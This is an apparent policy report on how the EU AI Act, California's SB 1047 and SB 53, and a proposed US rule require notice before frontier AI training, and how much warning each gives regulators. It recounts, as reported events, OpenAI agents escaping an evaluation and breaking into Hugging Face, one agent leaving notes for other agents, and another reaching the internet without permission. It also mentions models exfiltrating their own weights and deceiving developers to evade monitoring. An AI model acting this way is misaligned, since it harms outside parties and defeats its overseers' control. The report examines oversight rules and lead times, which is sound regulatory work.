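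In their study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, Erben and colleagues proposed that providers give notice when they commit resources, a few days to two weeks before training. By then the estimate of computing power is fairly reliable, and the company is unlikely to abandon the plan. A duty that began with infrastructure planning, up to a year ahead, would give the authority much more time but also produce notices about models that are never trained. Erben and colleagues also asked for more clarity on how certain a provider must be, which the phrase "reasonably likely" answers only in part. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

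To see how the dates work out, suppose a company's management approves a training run on Monday 1 February 2027. Its engineers have reserved 8,192 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days, or about 5.18 million seconds, and expect 40% utilisation. On the day of the approval they estimate:

8,192 × 10^15 × 0.40 × (5.18 × 10^6) ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

The work after pretraining would add to this total, but the company already knows that the model will cross the threshold.

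| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February | Management approves the run; the two weeks begin |
| 8 February | Pretraining starts |
| 15 February | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 15 March | The running total passes 10^25 FLOP |
| 9 April | Pretraining ends |

If the company waits until the deadline, it notifies the Commission a week into the run and about seven and a half weeks before the end. If the Act required notice only once the model had met the threshold, the deadline would be 29 March, eleven days before the end. The words "becomes known" therefore bring the deadline forward by six weeks.

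The starting date is open to argument. A company that put off its estimate until 7 February might claim that it had until 21 February. The Commission could reply that the company knew enough when it reserved the chips, perhaps in December. At the same utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in about three days, so a notice sent on the last permitted day could easily arrive after the model had crossed the threshold.

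### A short notice, and how to contest the classification

The notice can be brief. Under the guidelines, it should in particular give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. It need not cover the location of the cluster, the planned release date or the security of the weights. The US Bureau of Industry and Security would have asked about some of these subjects after each filing. In Europe, the provider gives such details later, under its other duties or when the AI Office asks for them.

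A provider may argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The usual argument is that the model will be less capable than the most advanced models. The provider bears the burden of proof and must supply benchmark results or forecasts of them. The Commission also strongly advises it to include other information relevant to capability, such as the architecture, the training data and the tools the model will use. The provider cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still poses risks that need continued assessment.

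Early notice makes this procedure hard to use. Article 52 allows the provider to present its arguments "with its notification", which for a planned model means before there is anything to test. Those arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question, but a model's particular abilities are hard to forecast. The Act expressly offers a later reassessment, after at least six months, only to providers whose models the Commission has designated by its own decision. A company confident of its case may be tempted to wait for test results, but it would then risk missing the notification deadline.

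Filing the arguments does not suspend any duties. Before rejecting them, the Commission shows the provider a draft decision, and the provider can respond. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end on the day it informs the provider, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so a training run could finish while the Commission is still considering the arguments.

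### What the provider must do next

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The guidelines leave some doubt about when these duties start. One passage says the duties apply once the model meets the legal condition, which is 15 March in the example. Elsewhere the Commission says the model's life begins with the large pretraining run, here on 8 February, and expects risk assessment throughout that life. A cautious provider would therefore start meeting the duties on the earlier date.

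Most providers demonstrate compliance through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document written by independent experts. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* confirms that the Commission and the member states regard the code as adequate for this purpose. Its Safety and Security chapter is for models with systemic risk and sets the following timetable:

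| What the signatory does | When |
|---|---|
| Confirms a Safety and Security Framework, its general plan for assessing and reducing risk | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission |
| Gives the AI Office the unredacted framework | Within five business days of confirming it |
| Gives the AI Office a Model Report on the risks of the particular model and the measures taken | By release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases, with an interim report |
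| Sends a first report on a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days of learning of it, depending on the harm |

Only the framework has a deadline counted from the notice. The company in the example would have to confirm its framework by 15 March, the day the running total passes the threshold, and deliver it by 22 March. A company that already has such models on the market will have a framework in place. The framework must name the people responsible for the risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that Measure 8.1 of the code divides this responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

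The framework must also set trigger points for lighter tests during development, and a signatory may define these points by training compute. Some of the chapter's requirements therefore apply while the model is still being trained, but the AI Office receives the detailed account of what the finished model can do only around the time of release.

The code gives developers 2 days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Commission considers it a serious breach if someone steals the model's parameters or if the model itself copies them out of the company's control, either of which could happen before release.

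These rules do not require the provider to get permission to train or to wait for an answer to its notice. The company in the example could start training on 8 February before sending its notice. The guidelines encourage informal cooperation during training, but mainly to help the provider comply and reach the market on time. *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (Euronews, September 2026) reported that the Commission president wants a slower pace at the frontier, but Article 52 does not give the Commission the power to impose one.

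### Models that stay inside the company

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a provider is anyone who places a model on the market. A company could therefore describe a large training run as research and send no notice, at least until it decided to sell the model.

The Commission reads the exception fairly narrowly. Its guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. An unreleased model that runs part of a commercial chatbot service would probably count as placed on the market. It is less clear whether a model that only helps engineers design the next model would count.

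This question became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) recounts OpenAI's report that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the attack, and argues that companies cannot assume the Act exempts unreleased models. If the narrower reading of the Act is right, the Commission may get no advance notice of some of the models that could do harm earliest.

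### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not punish a provider that failed to notify, but the duty still applied. Companies already training or planning such models on 2 August 2025, for release after that date, had two weeks to send their notices. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, gain access to a model for evaluation, require measures to reduce risk, and restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €15 million for a company with a turnover below €500 million, and €300 million for one with a turnover of €10 billion.

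The Commission can fine a provider that fails to notify it, and can designate the model without the provider's cooperation. Refusing a request for information is a separate ground for a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), and the Commission may evaluate models before release. These powers give the notice more weight than it would have had in the United States. But the strongest of them concern access to the European market, so they would be much less of a threat to a company that trained a dangerous model and never offered it there.

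In its answers to providers' questions, the European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues as its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases when these are not enough. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler found the Office's approach before August very cooperative and the new requests less simple than their title suggested. The Office has also opened a whistleblower channel, through which it could learn of a training run that a provider had failed to notify.

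Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that have not signed have the same legal duties but must show compliance by other means, and they can expect more requests for information.

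Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do with early notices. A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for active enforcement, wants the Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. This would be easier if only those providers met the threshold.

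### A threshold that catches too many models

Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of ability, which takes less and less compute to reach as algorithms improve. They add that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier, because methods change so quickly. By April 2026, the 10^25 threshold was already far too low for their aim. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

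The Commission has since said that the threshold is under review, but the rules on notice have not changed. According to the National Law Review, the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed other parts of the AI Act, kept the original timetable for the provisions on general-purpose models. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no changes to Article 52.

Providers can contest a classification, which offers some relief while the compute threshold stays the same. The standard for "high-impact capabilities" changes with the most advanced models of the day, and the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. A provider planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has a better case in 2026 than it would have had in 2023. But it still has to send the notice and assemble the evidence, and the AI Office has to review it.

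Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A provider could reasonably claim that protection for an unannounced training run. The public might then not learn of a planned model until its release, even if the Commission had known about it for months.

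## What did California propose to require before training, and what did it enact?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to put safeguards in place before they began training their largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but it requires nothing of a newcomer until its first training run begins, and it doesn't require any developer to announce a planned run. State law matters here because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in California, according to the state's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

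### The early drafts

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Early drafts relied on the developer's judgement before training. In one version, a developer could determine in advance that its model qualified for a "limited duty exemption" if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction. A developer that could not exclude this had to put safeguards in place before it started training.

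This design was flawed because nobody can reliably predict from a training plan whether a model will have a particular ability. A developer could have justified an exemption with some confidence for a model slightly weaker than an existing harmless one, but could not honestly have done so for the most capable model yet, the kind that worried the bill's supporters.

The bill as introduced also covered models below the compute threshold if their developers could reasonably expect them to perform about as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have kept equally capable models covered as better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train them. But developers would have had to forecast test results, so those near the cutoff could not have been sure before training whether the bill applied.

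Both features were gone by the summer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, describes a version that defined covered models by computation and cost alone. The committee's amendments removed the exemption. The amended bill would have given every developer of a model above the threshold the same duties, whatever the developer expected the model to be able to do.

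### Duties before the first training run

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the final version passed at the end of August, set out what a developer had to do "before beginning to initially train a covered model". The main duties were to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers
- be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model itself and any copies or modified versions under the developer's control
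- write a safety and security protocol and make senior staff responsible for following it
- publish the protocol, with redactions where necessary, and send a copy to the state's Attorney General

The protocol had to include a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, or similarly serious harm. The developer also had to explain how the tests accounted for later modifications to the model, and under what conditions it would order a shutdown. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it.

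The bill required developers to prepare before training, but not to get permission, and the Assembly committee stressed that it created no licensing regime. The June version required the protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce an unreasonably dangerous model. The final text required "reasonable care", a more realistic standard because a developer can take care in planning a model but can hardly give assurances about one that does not exist yet.

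Before using or releasing a covered model, the developer also had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm. The developer could not use the model commercially or release it if the risk was unreasonable. During training and evaluation, the model was subject only to the safeguards that the developer had set up before training.

SB 1047's duty to send the protocol to the Attorney General would have worked somewhat like notice before training, though the bill had no duty by that name. Companies would have had to send the protocol before training, so the state and the public would have learned from a company's first one that it was preparing a run above the threshold. They would have learned little else, because the bill did not require the protocol to give the start date, the planned training compute or the location of the cluster. A company might also have reused its published protocol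 for its next model, and a second copy would have been easy to overlook.

Enforcement was fairly mild for a developer whose model had caused no harm. The blogger thezvi explains in *Guide to SB 1047* that the Attorney General could seek fines for a lack of reasonable care only if it caused or materially enabled critical harm. Otherwise, the remedy was a court order.

### Two tests, of compute and of cost

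To be covered, a model had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The developer was to calculate that cost from average cloud prices at the start of training, whether it rented or owned its chips. It could estimate both figures before training, and a price change during training could not change the result.

A model had to pass both tests to be covered, so the stricter test determined whether the bill applied. On the assumptions behind Clark's estimate, 10^26 operations cost about $69 million, so a run of that size would not have been covered. A developer would have reached $100 million at about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If rental prices had then halved from $2 to $1 per chip-hour, that threshold would have risen to 2.9 × 10^26. The cost test protected smaller companies, but it would also have exempted more models of a given size as computation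 became cheaper.

From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold each year by regulation, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The $100 million threshold would have changed only with inflation.

A company that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model also became a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The compute test was normally stricter than the cost test, since that much computation would cost about $21 million on Clark's assumptions.

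### Checks on customers of computing clusters

The bill did not rely only on developers. It also placed duties on anyone who operated a large computing cluster, which it defined by the same network speed and peak performance as the 2023 US executive order, though without the condition that the machines stand in a single data centre. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to:

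- obtain the customer's identity and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- record the internet addresses from which the customer used the cluster, and when
- keep these records for seven years and give them to the authorities on request
- be able to shut down the machines used for the training

This is the June version, as the Assembly committee summarised it. The final bill kept the main elements. The cluster operator would have had to ask about the customer's plans, so someone other than the developer would have known about a large run in advance. The federal reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed later in 2024 had no comparable requirement for American customers.

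But operators would have had to hand over their records only when the state asked, and officials would have had little reason to ask about a planned run they had never heard of. The checks also depended on the developer being another company's customer, so a company such as Google or Meta, which trains models in its own data centres, would have been assessing itself.

### Newsom's veto and the replies to it

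The state Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, but opposition grew over the summer. Trade associations including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed the bill, and eight of the state's representatives in Congress, unusually, also intervened against it. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". His objection has become stronger since Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models used less than 10^26 operations. It is a good argument for covering more models, or for reviewing the threshold often, which the bill allowed, but a weaker one for having no safeguards on the largest models.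 Heim and Koessler, who defend compute as a crude first filter, already concede that some dangerous models will pass through.

Newsom also complained that the bill took no account of how people would use a model. It applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system would operate in a high-risk setting, make critical decisions or handle sensitive data. A rule that applies before training cannot depend on how customers will eventually use the model, though this criticism would be decisive for many AI laws. Some of the dangers that SB 1047 addressed do not depend on customers' use either, since a thief who copies a model from the company's servers need not use it as the company intended.

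The Assembly committee had already called the standards "not onerous" in its analysis, because they applied only to models costing over $100 million and broadly matched procedures that the developers already claimed to follow. That argument is persuasive about paperwork but less so about legal risk, because a duty that the Attorney General can enforce in court is a heavier commitment than a promise that a company can revise when it likes.

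The governor also argued that regulation should rest on empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Wiener called it absurd to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and said the veto left developers of extremely powerful technology without binding restrictions from American policymakers.

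Newsom asked a group of researchers to do the analysis. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It favoured transparency and outside verification, and Wiener used it as the basis for a second attempt.

### What SB 53 kept

Wiener already had a narrower AI bill, SB 53, before the Legislature. In July 2025 he rewrote it to follow the working group's recommendations, according to his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Legislators then narrowed it further by dropping independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and raising the revenue at which a company counts as large from $100 million to $500 million, according to *SB 53*, a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January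 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the cost test. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the work into stages. The bill defines a "frontier developer" as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model above the threshold, and who has used or "intends to use" that much computing power.

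The words "intends to use" make the law apply from the first day of training, but no earlier. Suppose a company that has never trained such a model reserves 100,000 H100 chips in January for a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and starts training on 1 March. At 40% utilisation, the running total passes 10^26 on about 30 March. The company becomes a frontier developer on 1 March. Without the clause about intention, it could have argued that it was not covered until the end of the month. The law does not apply to it in January and February, even though it has already reserved the chips and planned the run.

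For OpenAI, Google and others that have already trained a model of this size, the definition matters less, because they remain frontier developers between runs. The gap in their case lies in the duties. No provision of SB 53 requires a developer to tell the state that it is planning a run, or that it has begun one. The duties that it does impose are these:

| When | Duty | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously, including before release | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk; review it every year and publish material changes within 30 days | Large frontier developers |
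| Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company | Large frontier developers |
| Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, before or after release | Report the incident to the state | All frontier developers |
| Within 24 hours, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell a suitable authority, such as the police | All frontier developers |
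| Before or at release | Publish a report on the model, including its intended uses and any general restrictions | All frontier developers |
| Before or at release | Add summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large frontier developers |

The summaries and incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. A large frontier developer that breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

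SB 53's framework keeps some of the preparation in SB 1047. A large developer must describe how it protects unreleased model weights, how it decides whether a model is safe enough for extensive internal use, and how it handles models that get around oversight. It must then follow what it has written. SB 1047 would have required certain safeguards before training, including the ability to shut a model down, while SB 53 largely lets the developer choose its safeguards. A large company that is new to frontier training needs a framework only once it starts its first run.

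The revenue test leaves another gap. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no product could train a model well above the threshold and still not count as a large developer. It would have to report incidents and publish the basic report at release, but it would not need a framework or have to send summaries of risks from internal use.

Those quarterly summaries are the closest SB 53 comes to an early warning. The law defines releasing a model as making it available to a third party, so a company can use a finished model internally for months without publishing anything about it. A summary could alert officials to such a model, but by then the model exists and staff are probably working with it. SB 53 also protects employees who tell the Attorney General about a serious danger. An employee could disclose an alarming plan this way, but the state cannot count on that happening.

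### The annual review

Critics pointed out almost immediately that SB 53's fixed threshold of 10^26 could become outdated. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. It added that more efficient methods could also put more capable and riskier models below the threshold.

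The Legislature's answer is a yearly review by the state's Department of Technology, set out in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the department must recommend whether and how to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider similar thresholds elsewhere, and the views of industry, academics and others. It must also consider three practical matters:

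- how far a person can tell, "before beginning to train or deploy" a model, whether the law will cover them, with the aim of making this possible earlier
- how complicated it is to decide who is covered
- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer

Compute meets these criteria better than a definition based on capabilities, because a developer can estimate compute before the run and a cloud company's records can help confirm it. The revenue test also meets them well, because it uses the previous calendar year's figure. The department could still recommend a lower compute threshold, such as the 10^25 that some have proposed, or a combination of tests, but the criteria make it hard to recommend a definition that can be applied only after training.

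SB 53 requires the department to consider whether a company can tell in advance that it will be covered, but it does not require the company to tell anyone. A definition that made this clear to companies would still make it much easier to add a requirement for notice before training, because they would already know which of their planned runs were covered.

The California Department of Technology can only recommend changes. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but legislators replaced this power with the department's review. The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026. Even if its first report recommends a new threshold, both houses of the Legislature would have to pass a bill and the governor would have to sign it, and developers may train several new models in the meantime.

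### The New York and Illinois laws

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which Ziosi (2026) describes as inspired by California's in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and finds that they centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Notice of planned training is not one of these common elements. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, but both deadlines apply to something a model has already done. A developer planning a very large run must therefore consider all three states' rules on frameworks and disclosure, but the law that requires it to announce the run is still the European Union's AI Act.

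### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. The incident was the first serious test of SB 53's reporting duty. The state concluded that it did not meet the law's threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

That conclusion is understandable given the definition of a "critical safety incident". Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term covers only single incidents that contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A break-in at a software company, in which nobody was hurt, falls far short of these thresholds.

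Under one part of the definition, a developer must report an incident even if nobody was injured. This part applies when a model deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation of their hacking skills, which was hardly designed to make them deceive OpenAI or attack an outside company. OpenAI therefore arguably had to report the incident, but this depended on showing that the agents had deceived it and that the deception had raised the risk of catastrophe. A reporting duty that needs so much argument is of little use to officials who have to respond quickly.

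Wiener thought Newsom had made a mistake in choosing the narrower law over SB 1047. The text supports him on incident reporting. SB 1047 defined an incident as an event that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in certain ways, such as a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of the controls on it. An event could qualify even if nobody was injured. The break-in would probably have qualified if the model had met the compute and cost tests. The June version would have given the developer 72 hours to report it.

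It is harder to say whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. The agents escaped during an evaluation, when the bill's duties before use and release would not yet have applied. Before it began training, OpenAI would have needed a protocol, security measures and a way to shut the model down, and a working shutdown might have limited the damage. But the security provisions were mainly meant to keep outsiders away from the model, and a company with a shutdown procedure may not notice in time that it should use it.

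*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the EU's AI Act, by contrast, required OpenAI to report the same incident, although similar incidents in future may not be reportable.

### Proposals since the break-in

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes within two months. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that some of the ideas, including a "kill switch" for emergencies, came from the bill he had vetoed. Newsom also wanted companies to report more kinds of incidents in which they lose control of a model.

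Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about how far the state's powers should go. In a letter of 15 October, Anthropic proposed letting the Attorney General ask a court to pause a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophe (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). The court could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or further work on it. OpenAI supported shutdown controls and auditors based inside the companies, but not court orders of this kind. Under Anthropic's proposal, a court could act before a model's release, but only after an independent evaluator had found a risk, so the model would already have to exist.

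The state's review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its recommendations. The state would set minimum safety standards itself, whereas SB 53 relies on each company's framework. Companies would report more kinds of incident and would need verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. It could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

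The recommendation closest to notice before training is for independent testing and verification "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment". The governor's summary does not propose that developers announce planned runs. An outside tester cannot examine a model during training without knowing that the run has begun, and a cap on self-improvement would be difficult to apply to a project the state discovered only afterwards, so the Legislature will probably have to add some form of early notice if it adopts either idea. Newsom has raised the possibility of a special legislative session on AI safety, but the recommendations have no legal force until legislators act.

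## How much time does notice before training give a government?

Notice before training may give a government more than six months before a model could first do harm, or no time at all. The amount of time depends on when the notice is due, how long each stage of development takes and which stage is the first dangerous one.

### From construction to internal use

A very large training run may begin with the construction of a data centre. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, finds that the big data centres it follows take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power capacity. One site of about that size, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI assumes that the final stage, from the completion of a building's roof to its first operation, takes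 about 150 days, during which workers install the racks and connect the network.

The construction of a new data centre gives the longest warning, but only of the first training run there. A company that already has a cluster can begin another run as soon as enough chips are free. Officials also cannot tell from a building site which models the data centre's future users will train.

Erben and colleagues describe a sequence for an individual run in which infrastructure planning starts 3 to 12 months before training, but the developer commits its chips only in the last two weeks. Training then typically takes two to six months. Among the notable models that Epoch AI tracks, training runs have grown longer by a factor of about 1.2 a year since 2010. Epoch AI expects this growth to stop at around nine months, because beyond that a developer would do better to start later with better chips and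 methods. On current trends, the largest runs would reach that limit in about 2027.

Companies rarely publish dates for post-training, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives some. The company began reinforcement learning runs for several research models during May and June 2026, and by 8 July it was running cybersecurity tests on one of them. At most about ten weeks passed between the start of that model's training run and the tests.

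Internal use can follow as soon as training ends. As an experiment, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the promise and considers it hopelessly inadequate. The promise would change nothing if the company normally waited longer than two weeks. Release can come much later, as with the three Anthropic models from August, September and November that were still unreleased in early December.

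### When lead time ends

A model can do harm without being released, so lead time should not be counted up to release. According to OpenAI, the model that drove the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that the company never intended to release. Counting up to release would have implied that the authorities had unlimited time to act.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 10 and 13 July, during tests of their hacking skills. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it applies to its public products because it wanted to know what the models could do without them. Such tests are necessary but dangerous, because the developer asks a model to use the abilities that worry people most. Lead time should therefore end at the first risky test or the first risky use inside the company, whichever comes earlier.

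In this case the trouble began even earlier. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in OpenAI's software storage system. On 26 May, six weeks before the tests that led to the break-in, an agent reached the internet without OpenAI's permission.

During reinforcement learning, unlike in pretraining, a model may run code and use other software, so it can affect real computers long before the developer considers it finished. A cautious authority would therefore plan to be ready by the time the model starts reinforcement learning with such tools. For some models this will be earlier than necessary, but being ready a few weeks early does little harm.

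### Larger clusters cross the threshold sooner

The time a run needs to cross a threshold follows from the size of the cluster:

time = threshold ÷ (chips × useful operations per second per chip)

At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A run on 25,000 of these chips reaches 10^26 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. The same run takes 29 days on 100,000 chips and 3 days on a million.

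Clusters of a million chips now exist. Epoch AI lists the largest data centres by computing power, measured in H100 equivalents because newer chips are faster than the H100. The last column applies the formula above to each data centre.

| Date | Largest data centre | H100 equivalents | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 29 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 14 |
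| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 10 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 6 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | 4 |
| July 2026 (projected) | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 3 |
| October 2027 (projected) | Goodnight | 2 million | 1.4 |

The record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the shortest possible time to reach a fixed threshold has halved every seven months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers a longer period, finds that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months.

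A cluster of about 207,000 chips reaches 10^26 FLOP in two weeks, the time the EU gives a provider to send its notice. The largest data centre passed this size in the first half of 2025. About 21,000 chips would reach the EU's own threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the same time, not many more than the 16,384 that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. A million chips would reach it in about seven hours.

These are minimum times, and most runs will take longer. Companies need many of their chips to serve customers and run experiments, and some data centres have several users; Epoch AI names three for Colossus 2. Keeping a million chips busy on one model is also harder than keeping 25,000 busy, so utilisation may fall below 40%.

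Developers have mostly used extra chips to train larger models, which is why runs have become longer even as clusters have grown. A run that used a million chips for 90 days would perform about 3.1 × 10^27 operations. It would cross 10^26 on the third day, with twelve weeks of pretraining still to go, so the early crossing would do little harm whether the duty to notify depends on the developer's plan or on the crossing itself.

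The problem is greatest for runs that are only moderately above the threshold. Grok 4's training run, the largest publicly known when Epoch AI compiled its summary, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On a million chips, a run of this size would take about two weeks. A company could approve it, start it the same day and finish it around the time its notice to the European Commission was due.

### The same run under different rules

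An example shows how far the rules differ. Suppose a developer approves a training run on 16 April 2027 and begins pretraining on 10 May, using 100,000 H100 chips for 60 days. The run uses about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP and ends on 9 July. On 19 July the developer starts reinforcement learning in which the model can use other software, so lead time ends that day. Suppose also that the American rule proposed in 2024 and California's SB 1047 had both become law.

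| Rules | What officials receive | Latest date | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed US rule, if the developer had settled its plan by 15 April | Email identifying the planned run | 15 April | 95 days |
| Proposed US rule, with the plan settled on 16 April | The same email | 15 July | 4 days |
| EU AI Act | Notice with an estimate of training compute | 30 April | 80 days |
| SB 1047 | Safety protocol, if it is the developer's first covered model | Before 10 May | At least 70 days |
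| SB 53 | No notice of the run | None | None |

Under the American rule, if a company settles its plan one day later, the government loses 91 days of warning. By 15 July, pretraining is already over. The rule as published in the Federal Register may even have let companies complete some runs without giving notice. Its introduction describes reports on both past-quarter and planned activities, but the provision on what a notification must identify mentions only activities planned for the next six months. A company that started and finished a run between two filing dates could have argued that it had nothing to identify.

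The quarterly calendar works well for developers who plan far ahead. If a company has firm plans at least six months before a run, the first filing that covers the run falls between three and six months before the start. If the company settles its plan only two weeks before the start, a filing date falls within those two weeks only about 15% of the time, assuming that start dates are spread evenly over the year. Otherwise, the government learns of the run after it has begun. An additional deadline, such as 30 days before the start of any run, would have closed most of this gap.

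The EU deadline runs from when the developer knows the model will cross the threshold, so it does not depend on the calendar. In the example, the notice arrives ten days before pretraining. But a company can start training within the two weeks it has to give notice, and this weakness matters more with faster clusters. If the developer used a million chips for the same run, pretraining would take six days and end on 16 May. With the same ten-day gap before reinforcement learning, the Commission would get notice 26 days before reinforcement learning instead of 80. Under the American rule, the email would come 50 days after reinforcement learning began.

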